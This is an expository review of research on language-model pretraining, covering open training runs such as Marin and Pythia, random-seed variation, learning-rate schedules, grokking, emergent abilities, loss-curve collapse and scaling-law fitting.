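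The Marin project develops its models in public from the start. It provides model weights, training checkpoints, the data recipe and the code (Open Athena, *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched*, 2026). In October 2026 it released Snowball, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 2 billion of its 67 billion parameters for each token. The project trained Snowball on 10 trillion tokens, and according to Feuer's *Post-Training in the Open* (2026), everything needed to reproduce it is public. On 5 November, the project finished pretraining a larger model, with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active. It used 18 trillion tokens. The team published a forecast of the model's performance in advance and showed the run live.

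These large Marin models are not a suite like Pythia, because the recipe changed from one model to the next. Dial (2026), in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*, warns that Snowball's loss is not directly comparable with that of an earlier 129-billion-parameter model, because Snowball's data contained more code, which is easier to predict. During the training of the 535-billion-parameter model, the team also changed the data mixture twice and lengthened the context twice, from about 4,000 tokens to 16,000 and then to 65,000. Because the run is documented, outsiders can see when each change took place and allow for it.

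The project also produced two sets of models that are closer to controlled populations. The first is Delphi, a scaling suite of models trained with up to 10²³ arithmetic operations. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) describes it as the basis of the project's predictions. The second is a set of just over 1,000 small models, trained to help choose the data for the largest model. Held (2026), in *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining*, sorted the text into 200 groups by topic and quality and trained the small models on different mixtures of these groups. Their results are public, so others can reanalyse how the mixture affects benchmark scores.

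### One run is one sample

Pythia and Olmicro contain one run for each size and dataset. Training involves random choices, so each published model is one of many that the same recipe could have produced. Pythia's models of different sizes also see the training data in the same order. This removes one confounder from comparisons between sizes, but if that order had an unusual effect, all eight models could show it, and their agreement would look like independent confirmation.

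McCoy and colleagues gave an early demonstration of the problem in 2020 by fine-tuning the language model BERT repeatedly, changing only the random seed. The resulting models scored almost the same on the standard test but differed widely on a harder one. Training a single model and checking it on the standard test would not have revealed this variation. Every run started from the same pretrained model, however, so the study did not measure variation from pretraining.

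*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) repeated Pythia's pretraining at five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, to measure how much pretraining varies between runs. It added 45 runs to the existing five, which gave ten seeds per size and about 7,000 new checkpoints. Each new run had different initial weights and differently composed batches, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two.

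Average accuracy was mostly stable across seeds, but individual answers were less so. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical answers. After about 10,000 steps, κ settled near 0.5. If two models choose among four options and use each equally often, they agree on 25% of questions by chance and on 62.5% when κ is 0.5. Two seeds with the same score can thus give different answers to more than a third of the questions. A claim about average accuracy is much safer to extend to other seeds than a claim about how a model answers a particular question.

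Van der Wal and colleagues looked for seeds whose final accuracy on any of four tasks was more than two standard deviations from the average for their model size. Only seeds 3 and 4 of the 410-million-parameter model met this criterion, and they were also the only runs with sudden spikes in loss. A researcher with a single run of that size would have had a one-in-five chance of studying an outlier. However, this size may not be especially unstable, because if two outliers fell at random among the 50 runs, both would be the same size about 18% of the time.

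The outliers' weights also changed differently during training. Van der Wal and colleagues summarised the weights at each checkpoint with statistics such as their overall size, then fitted a model that assigned every checkpoint to one of five states. Normal runs passed through the states in sequence. The two outliers entered one of the states too early, never made the usual transition out of it and later fell back to earlier states. These deviations began long before accuracy dropped.

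The number of checkpoints that a 410-million-parameter run spent in each state explained 99% of the variation in final accuracy. But the regression has four free predictors and only ten runs, so it would explain about 44% of the variation on average even if the states were irrelevant, and much of the variation comes from two bad runs. For the 70- and 160-million-parameter models, which had no outliers, the states explained 41% and 3%. The method does not yet give a useful early warning, because reliable predictions needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

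Some failures are rare enough that even ten runs might miss them. While preparing the 535-billion-parameter run, Dial found a numerical error that made the output layer's weights collapse. It occurred at about one step in 10,000, and only in about one run in ten. The team found it because they were training many models in the month before launch. The final run was planned to occupy 768 GB200 chips for about 80 days, so repeating it with a second seed just to measure chance variation is hardly practical.

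### How seeds converge and diverge

Two models can have the same held-out loss and still make different predictions. Suppose model A assigns the correct next token a probability of 0.8 in one context and 0.2 in another, and model B does the reverse. Both have an average loss of 0.92 nats, although they disagree strongly in both contexts.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured such disagreement with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For two models θ and θ′ that differ only in their seed, it is

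$$D = \sum_{s} p_\theta(s)\,\log\frac{p_\theta(s)}{p_{\theta'}(s)},$$

where p(s) is the probability that a model gives to s as the next token. The divergence is zero when the predictions are identical. In the example above it is 0.83 nats in each context, if there are only two possible tokens. Fehlauer and colleagues averaged it over pairs of seeds and over 4,662 tokens of text that the models had not trained on, using five of the PolyPythias seeds at each size. They found four phases.

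| Phase | Training steps | Similarity between seeds | What the models are learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 to 16 | Almost constant | Very little; all tokens remain about equally likely |
| Sharp convergence | 16 to 256 | Rises quickly | How common each token is, regardless of context |
| Sharp divergence | 256 to 2,000 | Falls quickly | To use the context |
| Slow reconvergence | From 2,000 | Rises slowly in larger models | To make better use of distant context |

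The loss fell throughout, even while the models diverged sharply from one another. They were all getting closer to the true distribution of text, but in different ways. A smoothly falling loss curve is therefore no evidence that a model trained from another seed would have learned the same things at the same time.

Model size mattered mainly in the last phase. Runs with different seeds converged faster in the larger models, while those of the smallest model hardly reconverged and ended about as far apart as they had begun. This comparison includes seed 3, one of the two outliers at 410 million parameters, which if anything should have made the largest models look less alike. Runs became more alike on common words and on function words such as "the", but on rare tokens they ended further apart than at initialisation. Repeated runs are therefore most important for results about rare facts or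 specialised terms.

The sharp early phases coincide with the period when Pythia's learning rate rises from zero, and Fehlauer and colleagues acknowledge that this may have affected their results. They also found the last two phases in BERT models with different seeds. They could not check the early phases in those models, which have no public checkpoints between the start of training and step 20,000.

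### Crossing model recipes with data

Repeated training runs show how much results vary by chance, but not why models improve from one generation to the next. Newer models usually have both a newer architecture and newer data. A factorial experiment separates the effects of the two by training every architecture on every dataset.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models using combinations of recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025. For each year, they chose one openly published recipe (architecture, optimiser and hyperparameters) and one public text dataset. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the datasets range from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had recommended, to UltraFineWeb, which is far larger and more carefully filtered. They used several seeds and budgets of up to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations,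 enough to train a 290-million-parameter model on 5.8 billion tokens by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token.

Patel and Han compared models by their average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple choice. They chose this over held-out loss, which favours models trained on text similar to the test text, although it made the results noisier. They then expressed each improvement as a reduction in compute. At the largest budget, the newer data gave a 12.0-fold gain in efficiency and the newer recipes a 3.7-fold gain. If the gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold, and data account for roughly two-thirds of it on a logarithmic scale.

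Improvements from data and from the recipe were largely independent. If new data alone raise a score from 30 to 36, and a new recipe alone raises it from 30 to 32, an additive model predicts 38 for the two together. Such a model explained 88% of the variation in scores across the grid. The remaining 12% includes noise as well as any real interaction between recipe and data.

Patel and Han doubt that the 12-fold figure holds for larger models. A small network has little capacity to waste, so careful selection helps it a great deal, while a large one may train on mediocre text without much harm. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model would have to repeat it many times. They also think that compute efficiency undervalues work on architecture. Much of that work made it possible to train large models at all, but an innovation that keeps a huge run stable may bring no benefit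 at 10¹⁹ operations.

OpenWebText has only about 9 billion tokens, which a much larger run would soon exhaust, so the advantage of the newer and bigger collections could grow with scale. Recent datasets may also do better on some benchmarks because their developers often filter text by whether it improves a model's scores on similar tests. By the same estimate of operations, Marin's largest run used about 250,000 times as much compute as the largest runs in this experiment. The experiment is strong evidence about small models and public data, but only weak evidence about what has driven progress at the leading companies.

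### When a finding holds for other models

Whether a result carries over to other models depends partly on what kind of result it is. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) considers claims about a model's internal parts, such as its attention heads. These are parallel units within an attention layer, and each has its own pattern of drawing on earlier tokens. A researcher who finds a head with a particular function in one model might expect other models to resemble that model in any of five ways, which Trott calls axes of correspondence.

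| Axis | What the models would have in common |
|---|---|
| Functional | A component that does the same job |
| Developmental | The stage of training at which the component appears |
| Positional | The component's layer, counted exactly or as a fraction of the network's depth |
| Relational | The way the component works with others |
| Configurational | A region or shape that it occupies in the space of weights or activations |

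Induction heads do well on the first four. They find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token that followed it will come next. Researchers have found them in models of many sizes, where they emerge at similar times, tend to be at similar relative depths, and work with heads that attend to the previous token.

Trott tested two of the axes, the developmental and the positional, on even simpler heads, which attend to the immediately preceding token, using nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. These heads emerged at around step 1,000 in nearly every case, and a single curve accounted for 95% of the variation in their strength across all the models and checkpoints. Larger models developed them slightly earlier and more strongly. Their location was much less predictable. In the 14-million-parameter model, for example, they appeared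 in layer 3 with some seeds and layer 4 with others. The location found with one seed might therefore not hold for another, although the timing would.

Trott accepts that the test was easy. All the models shared their architecture and training data, and the measurements show only where the heads attended, not what they contributed to the predictions. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, went further by disabling heads that seem to help with ambiguous words, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". In the 14-million-parameter model, this clearly impaired the model's ability to tell the meanings apart. But the heads attended to the disambiguating word much less reliably when it was in a different position or was another part of speech. Some heads in the 410-million-parameter model were far less affected by these changes. Even the functional axis therefore depends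 on how strictly one defines a component's function, and components that look alike on the original sentences may do different things.

Most models have neither published seeds nor published checkpoints, so nobody can check most of these correspondences. Trott argues that the situation is even worse, because existing models are not a representative sample of possible models: companies and researchers built them for their own purposes. The question can still be important, and researchers can already use Pythia and OLMo 2 to study it. Many studies also need only some of the material. For instance, finding out whether a component sits at the same depth in several models does not require intermediate checkpoints.

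This reply justifies the work on small open models but gives little support for similar work on the largest systems. A researcher with one checkpoint from each of two companies can compare a component's function and position in the two models, but cannot tell whether a difference between the models is larger than the difference between two seeds of either one. The only available estimate of seed variation comes from much smaller models. Fehlauer and colleagues' results suggest that this variation shrinks as models grow, but their largest model had 410 million parameters, and two of the ten PolyPythias runs at that size went wrong.

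## What training curves show and hide

A training curve shows how quickly a model learned and whether training was unstable, which the final loss does not. Two runs can reach the same final loss even if the loss fell steadily in one and stalled, spiked and recovered in the other. Separate curves for different abilities show the order in which the model acquired them.

In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) followed a 3-million-parameter language model over 50,000 training steps. For many tokens in context, they estimated how each attention head's weights affected the prediction. At step 900, the heads hardly distinguished between kinds of token. By step 9,000 they responded differently to the beginnings and ends of words, and by step 17,500 the model had also formed its induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. Development was very similar across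 all four random seeds.

To read a curve correctly, one has to know what else was changing during the run. The learning rate almost always is.

### Checkpoints from the middle of a schedule

Developers usually raise the learning rate during a short warm-up and then lower it, often along a cosine curve. If the rate ends at a tenth of its peak after T steps, then, ignoring the warm-up, the rate at step t is

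$$\eta(t) = \eta_{\max}\left[0.1 + 0.45\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\right)\right].$$

The planned length T therefore affects every step, as *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) points out. At step 100,000, the learning rate is 55% of its peak in a run planned for 200,000 steps, but 10% in a run planned for 100,000. Both models have seen the same amount of text, but the finished one will usually have a lower loss.

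The reason is noise. Each training step uses a small batch, so its gradient only approximates the gradient for all the data. With a high learning rate, the weights move quickly towards better values but also keep jumping around them. *Survey of Optimizers* describes a river valley in which a high rate carries the model along the valley floor while it bounces between the walls, and a lower rate lets the bouncing die down. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, approximate the effect as

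$$L \approx F + \frac{\eta}{4}\,\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma),$$

where F is the loss that training without noise would have reached and Tr(Σ) is the total variance of the gradient noise. If the variance is the same, the extra loss at 55% of the peak rate is 5.5 times the extra loss at 10%.

Much of the improvement late in a training run comes from lowering the learning rate, not from the additional text. In *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations*, Hägele, Bakouch and colleagues (2024) held the rate constant for most of training and then lowered it quickly (the cooldown). The loss dropped sharply during the cooldown. It also fell smoothly along a straight line between the weights before and after the cooldown, which suggests that the model was settling into a basin it had already reached.

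A well-known misleading comparison concerns how to divide a compute budget between model size and data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers with ten times the compute to make the model 5.5 times larger and use 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, recommended increasing both equally, by about 3.2 times each. They argued that Kaplan and colleagues had used a learning-rate schedule of about 130 billion tokens for every model and read off losses partway through. Those losses were higher than completed runs with shorter schedules would have reached, so training on less data looked worse than it was. In Hoffmann and colleagues' tests, performance clearly suffered when the schedule was more than 25% longer than the run.

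Learning rate decay does affect the loss, but it explains little of the disagreement over how the best model size grows with compute. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) first corrects how the earlier study counted compute and how long it warmed up small models. After these corrections, the best model size grows as compute to the power of 0.6. Adding cosine decay lowers the exponent only to 0.57, still above the value of about 0.5 that Hoffmann and colleagues found.

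Released checkpoints raise the same problem. The Pythia models all have learning-rate schedules of the same length, so at any given step, models of different sizes are equally far through their schedules. Comparing a halfway Pythia checkpoint with a finished model from another family puts Pythia at a disadvantage. Rankings of training methods can also change late in a run. According to *Survey of Optimizers*, an optimiser that tolerates high learning rates may lead during the stable phase, while another gains more from the final decay.

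Finished runs are also hard to extend, because the final learning rate is generally too low for much further progress. Hägele and colleagues found that raising it again caused spikes in loss from which the model recovered slowly. *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* (2025) also reports that runs resumed after a cosine schedule end up worse than runs planned for the full length. An experiment that continues pretraining from a final checkpoint therefore partly measures the effect of restarting, which is another reason to keep a control branch on the original data.

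A constant learning rate followed by a cooldown avoids most of this. With a cooldown over the last 20% of steps, a 210-million-parameter model matched the best cosine runs at several training lengths. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens had an average benchmark score of 46.20 with a linear cooldown and 46.26 with a cosine schedule. One long run can also produce several finished models, because each cooldown can branch from the same constant phase. Training models for 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 steps would take 600,000 steps in total with separate cosine schedules, but 360,000 with a shared constant phase of 240,000 steps and cooldowns of 20,000, 40,000 and 60,000.

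In an existing cosine run, averaging the weights over a short stretch of training can partly replace the learning-rate decay that intermediate checkpoints lack. Hägele and colleagues averaged over windows of 500 steps, and the averaged models had about the same loss as completed shorter runs. Averaging also helped with a constant learning rate, but less than a cooldown did.

### Generalisation that arrives late

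Classical advice is to stop training when held-out error begins to rise. In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Nakkiran and colleagues showed that this can be too early. They trained image networks of different widths on CIFAR-10 after randomly changing some of the labels. In wide networks, test error fell, rose and then fell again as training went on, a pattern they called epoch-wise double descent. In networks of medium width, it fell and rose without a second descent, so early stopping was the right choice. At the first rise, nobody could have told from the curve alone whether error would fall again.

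In 2022, Power and colleagues described a much longer delay, which they named grokking. They trained small transformers on arithmetic tables, such as division modulo 97, with some entries held out. In one case the network fitted the training entries within 1,000 steps but took nearly a million to get the held-out entries right.

In 2023, Nanda and colleagues explained what happens during such a delay in a small transformer that learned addition modulo 113. By examining the weights, they found that the network represented numbers as waves of a few frequencies and added them using trigonometric identities. They had to identify this method before they could measure how much the network relied on it at each checkpoint. The method developed gradually while test accuracy was still poor, and test accuracy jumped when weight decay removed the memorised answers.

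These networks trained thousands of times on the same small datasets, unlike most language models. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for grokking in ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters. They counted a training text as memorised once its loss fell below a threshold and stayed near its final value. To measure generalisation, they lightly instruction-tuned each checkpoint and tested it on mathematics, code, common sense and science.

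One study found no grokking in the model as a whole, because different texts reached a low loss at different times and the benchmarks improved at different times. It did report "local" grokking. The researchers grouped texts by when the loss settled and test questions by when the model's answers became consistently correct, then paired groups with similar content. In the pairs they show, accuracy on the questions jumped well after the loss on the texts had levelled off.

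The jumps in accuracy are partly a product of how the questions are selected. If one selects questions that the model began to answer reliably at a certain checkpoint, accuracy on those questions will rise there. Low loss is also an unreliable sign of memorisation in a nearly single-pass training run because, as Li, Fan and Zhou acknowledge, the loss on a text may level off before the model has trained on it.

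Their other finding concerns the experts, the parts of each layer among which the model divides its work. After the loss on a group of texts had settled, the sequences of experts used for those texts became increasingly similar. The average difference between these sequences had a correlation of −0.93 to −0.98 with benchmark accuracy, depending on the subject, while validation loss had a much weaker correlation. The model was therefore still changing internally when its loss looked flat. The evidence that this change caused better generalisation is weaker, because there were at most ten checkpoints, and two quantities that both change steadily during training will correlate strongly even if they are unrelated.

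### Generalisation that disappears again

Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, repeated two standard grokking experiments but trained for much longer. In one, they trained a three-layer network on 1,000 images of handwritten digits, without weight decay, for 10 million steps, or about two million passes over the data. Test accuracy peaked at around a million steps and later collapsed, while training accuracy stayed perfect. Prakash and Martin give the final test accuracy as 0.5 but also say it fell to chance, which is 0.1 for ten digits.

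They tried to detect the collapse from the weights alone. The tail exponent α, averaged over two layers, was 4.0 at 100,000 steps, 2.9 near the peak and 1.1 at the end. This fits Martin's view that values well below 2 indicate overfitting. However, α fell below 2 only after test accuracy had dropped, so in this experiment it could confirm the collapse but not predict it. In the second experiment, a small transformer that learned modular addition, α was higher during the collapse, about 3.1 in one case. A user would therefore need to know the kind of network before interpreting a change in α.

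Prakash and Martin treat α as a secondary signal and rely mainly on "correlation traps". To find them, they shuffle all the weights in a layer and look for eigenvalues far above the limit for a random matrix. Shuffling destroys the arrangement of the weights but keeps their values, so any such eigenvalue must come from the values, for example from a few enormous weights. The digit network had no traps up to its peak. At the end it had an average of 7.5 in the first layer and one in the second. With weight decay it still had two in the first layer and one in the second, although test accuracy fell only slightly, so finding a trap does not show how far accuracy has fallen.

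They also found many layers with α below 2 in two of OpenAI's open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, and suggest, without testing it, that this may harm performance. Neither model's training is likely to have resembled two million passes over 1,000 images.

*Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott, 2026) reports the reverse of grokking, with models generalising before they memorised. The models were small transformers trained on an artificial language that allows two million six-token strings. A model that has learned the grammar perfectly but memorised nothing about the training set needs log₂(2,000,000) = 20.9 bits to encode a string, while uniform guessing over the 60-token vocabulary needs 35.4. If a model needs fewer than 20.9 bits per training string, it must have memorised something about the training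 set.

At first, the loss on training strings and held-out strings fell together towards 20.9 bits. The smallest model stayed near that level for a million steps. In the two larger models, training loss kept falling and held-out loss rose, most of all in the largest. These models generalised first and memorised later, which is the classical pattern of overfitting. Whether memorisation comes before or after generalisation depends on the task and the network, so high training accuracy isn't enough to tell which stage a model has reached.

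### When the metric creates the jump

A curve can also jump because of how researchers score the answers. Suppose a model has to produce a ten-token answer and gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. The whole answer is right with probability p¹⁰.

| Probability per token | Whole answer right | Loss per token (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 0.69 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
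| 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.05 |

The loss improves throughout training, but the score for whole answers stays near zero for a long time and then climbs steeply. Small tests exaggerate this pattern. If a model has an independent 0.5 probability of getting each token right in a ten-token answer, a test of 100 questions will show no correct answers about 91% of the time.

This arithmetic is central to a dispute about emergent abilities. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) collected tasks on which models scored near chance up to a certain scale and much better beyond it. It defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models could not have predicted it. The paper's curves plot performance against scale, but the same measurement problem affects curves over training steps.

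Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the choice of metric produces many of these jumps. When they scored GPT-3 models on arithmetic by the number of wrong digits instead of by whole answers, performance improved smoothly with size. With larger test sets, they also found that small models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, over 92% of the apparent cases of emergence came from two metrics. One requires an exact match, and the other gives credit on a multiple-choice question only when the model assigns the highest probability to the right option. Schaeffer and colleagues also made ordinary image networks appear to have emergent abilities by choosing a harsh enough metric.

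In defence of emergence, Wei argued that an exact match is often what matters, since a sum that is nearly right is still wrong. Wei and colleagues had already noted that loss on some of the tasks improved before accuracy did. Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that performance on some benchmarks stayed at chance until pretraining loss fell below a threshold, even with continuous metrics. If so, the choice of metric cannot explain every jump. Grokking is another counterexample, because test loss drops abruptly as accuracy rises.

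A smooth metric also does not guarantee a good forecast of the score people care about. In a multiple-choice question, the probability of the correct option may rise steadily while that of one wrong option rises faster, so the model still answers incorrectly. Schaeffer and colleagues made this point themselves in 2024. The independence assumption in the table is also unrealistic, since an early mistake in a calculation often spoils the later digits. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument that a jump in a score does not imply a jump in the model is therefore convincing, but it leaves open how well anyone could have predicted the score beforehand.

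### Loss curves that coincide

Loss curves can be very regular if researchers control how the models are trained. Qiu and colleagues trained transformers with about 10 to 80 million parameters on chess games and generated images. They trained each model for the number of tokens t* that makes the best use of compute at its size, then rescaled its loss curve:

$$\ell(x) = \frac{L(x\,t^*) - L_0}{L(t^*) - L_0}.$$

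Here x is the fraction of training completed and L₀ is an estimate of the lowest loss that any amount of compute could reach. After rescaling, the curves for all sizes were nearly identical.

Their explanation starts with models trained at a constant learning rate. Suppose the loss above L₀ is the sum of one term that shrinks with training and another that shrinks with model size. When training length is optimal, the final ratio of the two terms is the same for every model size. For example, if the terms end up equal and the first is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tokens, then a quarter of the way through training the first term is twice its final value. The second term doesn't change during training, so the loss above L₀ at that point is (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5 times its final value, whatever the model's size. A decaying learning rate changes the shape of the curve, but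 by about the same factor at every size.

With a decaying learning rate, the rescaled loss curves of different models differed less than the ordinary loss curves of a single model trained with different seeds. This held for as much as the last half of training. It can happen because each run is divided by its own final loss. A run whose loss is slightly high by chance late in training usually also finishes slightly high, so the division cancels much of the chance variation. Scaling the learning rate badly with width broke the match, even among small models whose final losses were virtually the same. Comparing whole curves can therefore expose a poor training recipe before it visibly affects the final loss.

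Qiu and colleagues call their experiments a proof of concept. Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling with Collapse*, extended the result to language models with up to 3.9 billion parameters. They found that the curves coincide when models have the same schedule shape, the same number of tokens per parameter and the same value of

$$\tau = \frac{B}{\eta\lambda D},$$

where B is the batch size in tokens, η the learning rate, λ the weight decay and D the total number of training tokens. τ is roughly the fraction of the run over which the optimiser averages its updates. The curves of Meta's Llama 2 models do not coincide, because both τ and the number of tokens per parameter vary with size. Tokens per parameter also vary in Pythia, so one should not expect its curves to coincide either.

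The shared curve proved useful for finding faults. In one run with 1.8 billion parameters, the smoothed training loss rose visibly only after 90% of training. When Bergsma and colleagues compared it with the rescaled curve of a 500-million-parameter model, they saw that the problem had started at about 60%, when the job restarted on different hardware allocations. They traced it to a numerical error that occurred only with certain batch sizes on each device. After they fixed it and restarted from an earlier checkpoint, the run followed the expected curve.

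In the longest runs, the larger models' training loss fell further than expected towards the end, but their held-out loss did not. A generalisation gap had begun to appear, so the training curve alone made the models look better than they were.

Bergsma and colleagues also used the shared curve to stop unpromising runs early. By predicting each run's final loss, they could choose a nearly optimal weight decay after 30% of training for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and after 10% for one with 3.3 billion. Picking the run with the lowest loss so far failed for the smaller model, because curves with different values of τ can cross. An outsider with one loss curve from a company cannot do any of this without smaller models trained by the same recipe.

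### Predictability in the weights

A loss curve reduces millions of changing weights to one number per step. In *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics*, Wang, Tang and Qi (2026) instead asked how well the weights' recent movement predicts their next movement. They collected 139 training runs of image networks. The main comparison used 30 of these, covering five architectures and six optimiser settings. They also used the public checkpoints of Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters.

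Their simplest measure is the share of weights whose latest change has the same direction as their net change over the next five checkpoints. Random directions would give a score of 0.5. Biases and normalisation parameters, which make up a small part of a network, were more predictable than the large weight matrices in 29 of 32 comparisons. In the smallest Pythia model, the matrices soon fell below 0.5, meaning their weights tended to reverse direction, as expected if they were bouncing between the walls of a valley. Small groups of weights within the matrices were much more predictable than the rest, but they were usually not the same groups over time.

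Some changes in this model would have been hard to locate from its loss. In the attention layers, the matrices that determine where each head attends and what it reads became more predictable from about step 50,000, near the lowest point of the smoothed training loss. Their predictability peaked at about step 75,000, when the loss had already begun to rise. The other matrices changed less and at different times. Wang, Tang and Qi caution that the timing does not show that the changes in the attention matrices caused the change in the loss, or the reverse.

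The scores for image networks and Pythia are not directly comparable, because the image networks' checkpoints are one pass over the data apart and Pythia's are 1,000 steps apart. Most of the main image runs also had only one seed. Predictable training was not necessarily good training, as some optimisers with strong final accuracy had high scores and others had low ones.

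## Inferring the behaviour of large models from small ones

Researchers can train hundreds of small models for the price of one large one, so most controlled experiments on language models use small models. Their argument for applying the results to large models is roughly that a regularity holds across a range of small sizes and nothing relevant to it changes beyond that range, so it holds for large models too.

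Predicting a large model's behaviour from small ones assumes that the small models show a real regularity and that it still holds at the larger size. Both assumptions are hard to check. The regularity may be a product of how the researchers tuned their small models, or several regularities may fit the same results. A larger model also needs a different learning rate, may run out of fresh text, and can learn skills that a small one lacks the capacity for. Often the only way to find out whether such a change breaks the regularity is to train the large model.

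### Two formulas for the same losses

The simplest scaling law for model size is

$$L(N) = E + A N^{-a},$$

where L is the held-out loss and N the number of parameters. E is the irreducible loss, a floor that would remain however large the model became. A and a determine how high the loss starts above the floor and how fast it falls.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, used a pure power law, which predicts that loss approaches zero as models grow. They trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found an exponent of about 0.076, so doubling the size reduced the loss by about 5%. They saw no departure from this trend in their largest models, but conceded that the loss must level off before it reaches zero.

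The choice between the two forms can matter a great deal. Suppose a model with 100 million parameters has a loss of 2.47 and one with 1 billion has a loss of 2.05. A law with E = 1.7, A = 406 and a = 0.34 fits both results, and so does a pure power law with an exponent of 0.081.

| Parameters | Loss with a floor of 1.7 | Loss with no floor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 3.39 | 2.98 |
| 100 million | 2.47 | 2.47 |
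| 1 billion | 2.05 | 2.05 |
| 10 billion | 1.86 | 1.70 |
| 1 trillion | 1.73 | 1.18 |

A run at 10 million parameters would distinguish between the two. If the amount of text grows in proportion to the model, compute grows with the square of the model's size, so this run would use a hundredth as much compute as the one at 100 million. But the smallest models are also the easiest to tune badly, so a loss of 3.39 might reflect a poor learning rate rather than a floor.

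Adding more runs does not always settle the matter. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, examined four published sets of runs using the most common formula, which has a separate term for the number of training tokens D:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

Researchers usually fit a scaling law by starting a numerical search from many initial guesses and keeping the best result. Mlodozeniec and Frei did this with 3,125 guesses, then looked for other parameter values that matched the data at least as well. They extrapolated all these fits to 300 times the largest training compute. Depending on the dataset, the most optimistic and most pessimistic fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute they predicted would be needed to reach a given loss.

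Part of that range comes from imperfect searching, since the standard method's fitting error was between 2% and 180% above the lowest possible. A perfect search would not remove the ambiguity, because on artificial data, two fits within 1% of the lowest possible error still differed by a factor of 75. Mlodozeniec and Frei therefore propose reporting the whole range of near-optimal forecasts, and provide an algorithm that computes guaranteed limits for it. Those limits apply only to the chosen formula and would not reveal that it was the wrong one.

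The formula above also assumes that model size and data contribute separately to the loss. *Skaling* (2026) tests a law in which the two interact, as they did in a formula by Kaplan and colleagues. It fits both laws to low-compute runs and compares their forecasts for 112 runs that used more compute. The new law's average error was 0.60%, about a quarter of the error of the law with separate terms.

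### Why Kaplan and Hoffmann disagreed

The formula with separate terms also yields a rule for spending compute. For a fixed budget C of about 6ND operations, the loss is lowest when αA/N^α equals βB/D^β, which gives

$$N \propto C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}.$$

If α and β are equal, parameters and tokens should both grow as the square root of compute. If β is three times α, parameters should grow as C^0.75 and tokens as C^0.25.

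Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and estimated that the optimal number of parameters grows as compute to the power of about 0.5, whereas Kaplan and colleagues had estimated a power of 0.73. This difference led the two groups to give conflicting advice on how to use extra compute.

To test their rule, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. It used the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters, but four times as much text, and it did better on a wide range of tasks. This is good evidence that Gopher was too large for the compute used to train it, although a single comparison cannot determine the exponent.

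The learning-rate schedule explains little of the disagreement between the two groups. Porian and colleagues identified the main causes in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. They reproduced the earlier result on two web datasets, using models with 5 to 901 million parameters, and then corrected the details of the runs one after another. The table shows the exponent for model size after each correction.

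| Setup | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Close to that of Kaplan and colleagues | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Compute of the last layer included | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Shorter warm-up for smaller models | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Optimiser settings tuned for each size, no decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

Kaplan and colleagues left the last layer, which turns the network's internal state into token probabilities, out of their compute count. This understated the compute by about 10% for the larger models and about 90% for the smallest. They also used the same warm-up of 3,000 steps, or 1.57 billion tokens, for every model. Hoffmann and colleagues' rule of roughly 20 tokens per parameter gives a model with 5 million parameters only 100 million tokens, so its training should end long before that warm-up does. The batch size was also a problem, because at about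 524,000 tokens per batch, 100 million tokens provide fewer than 200 training steps.

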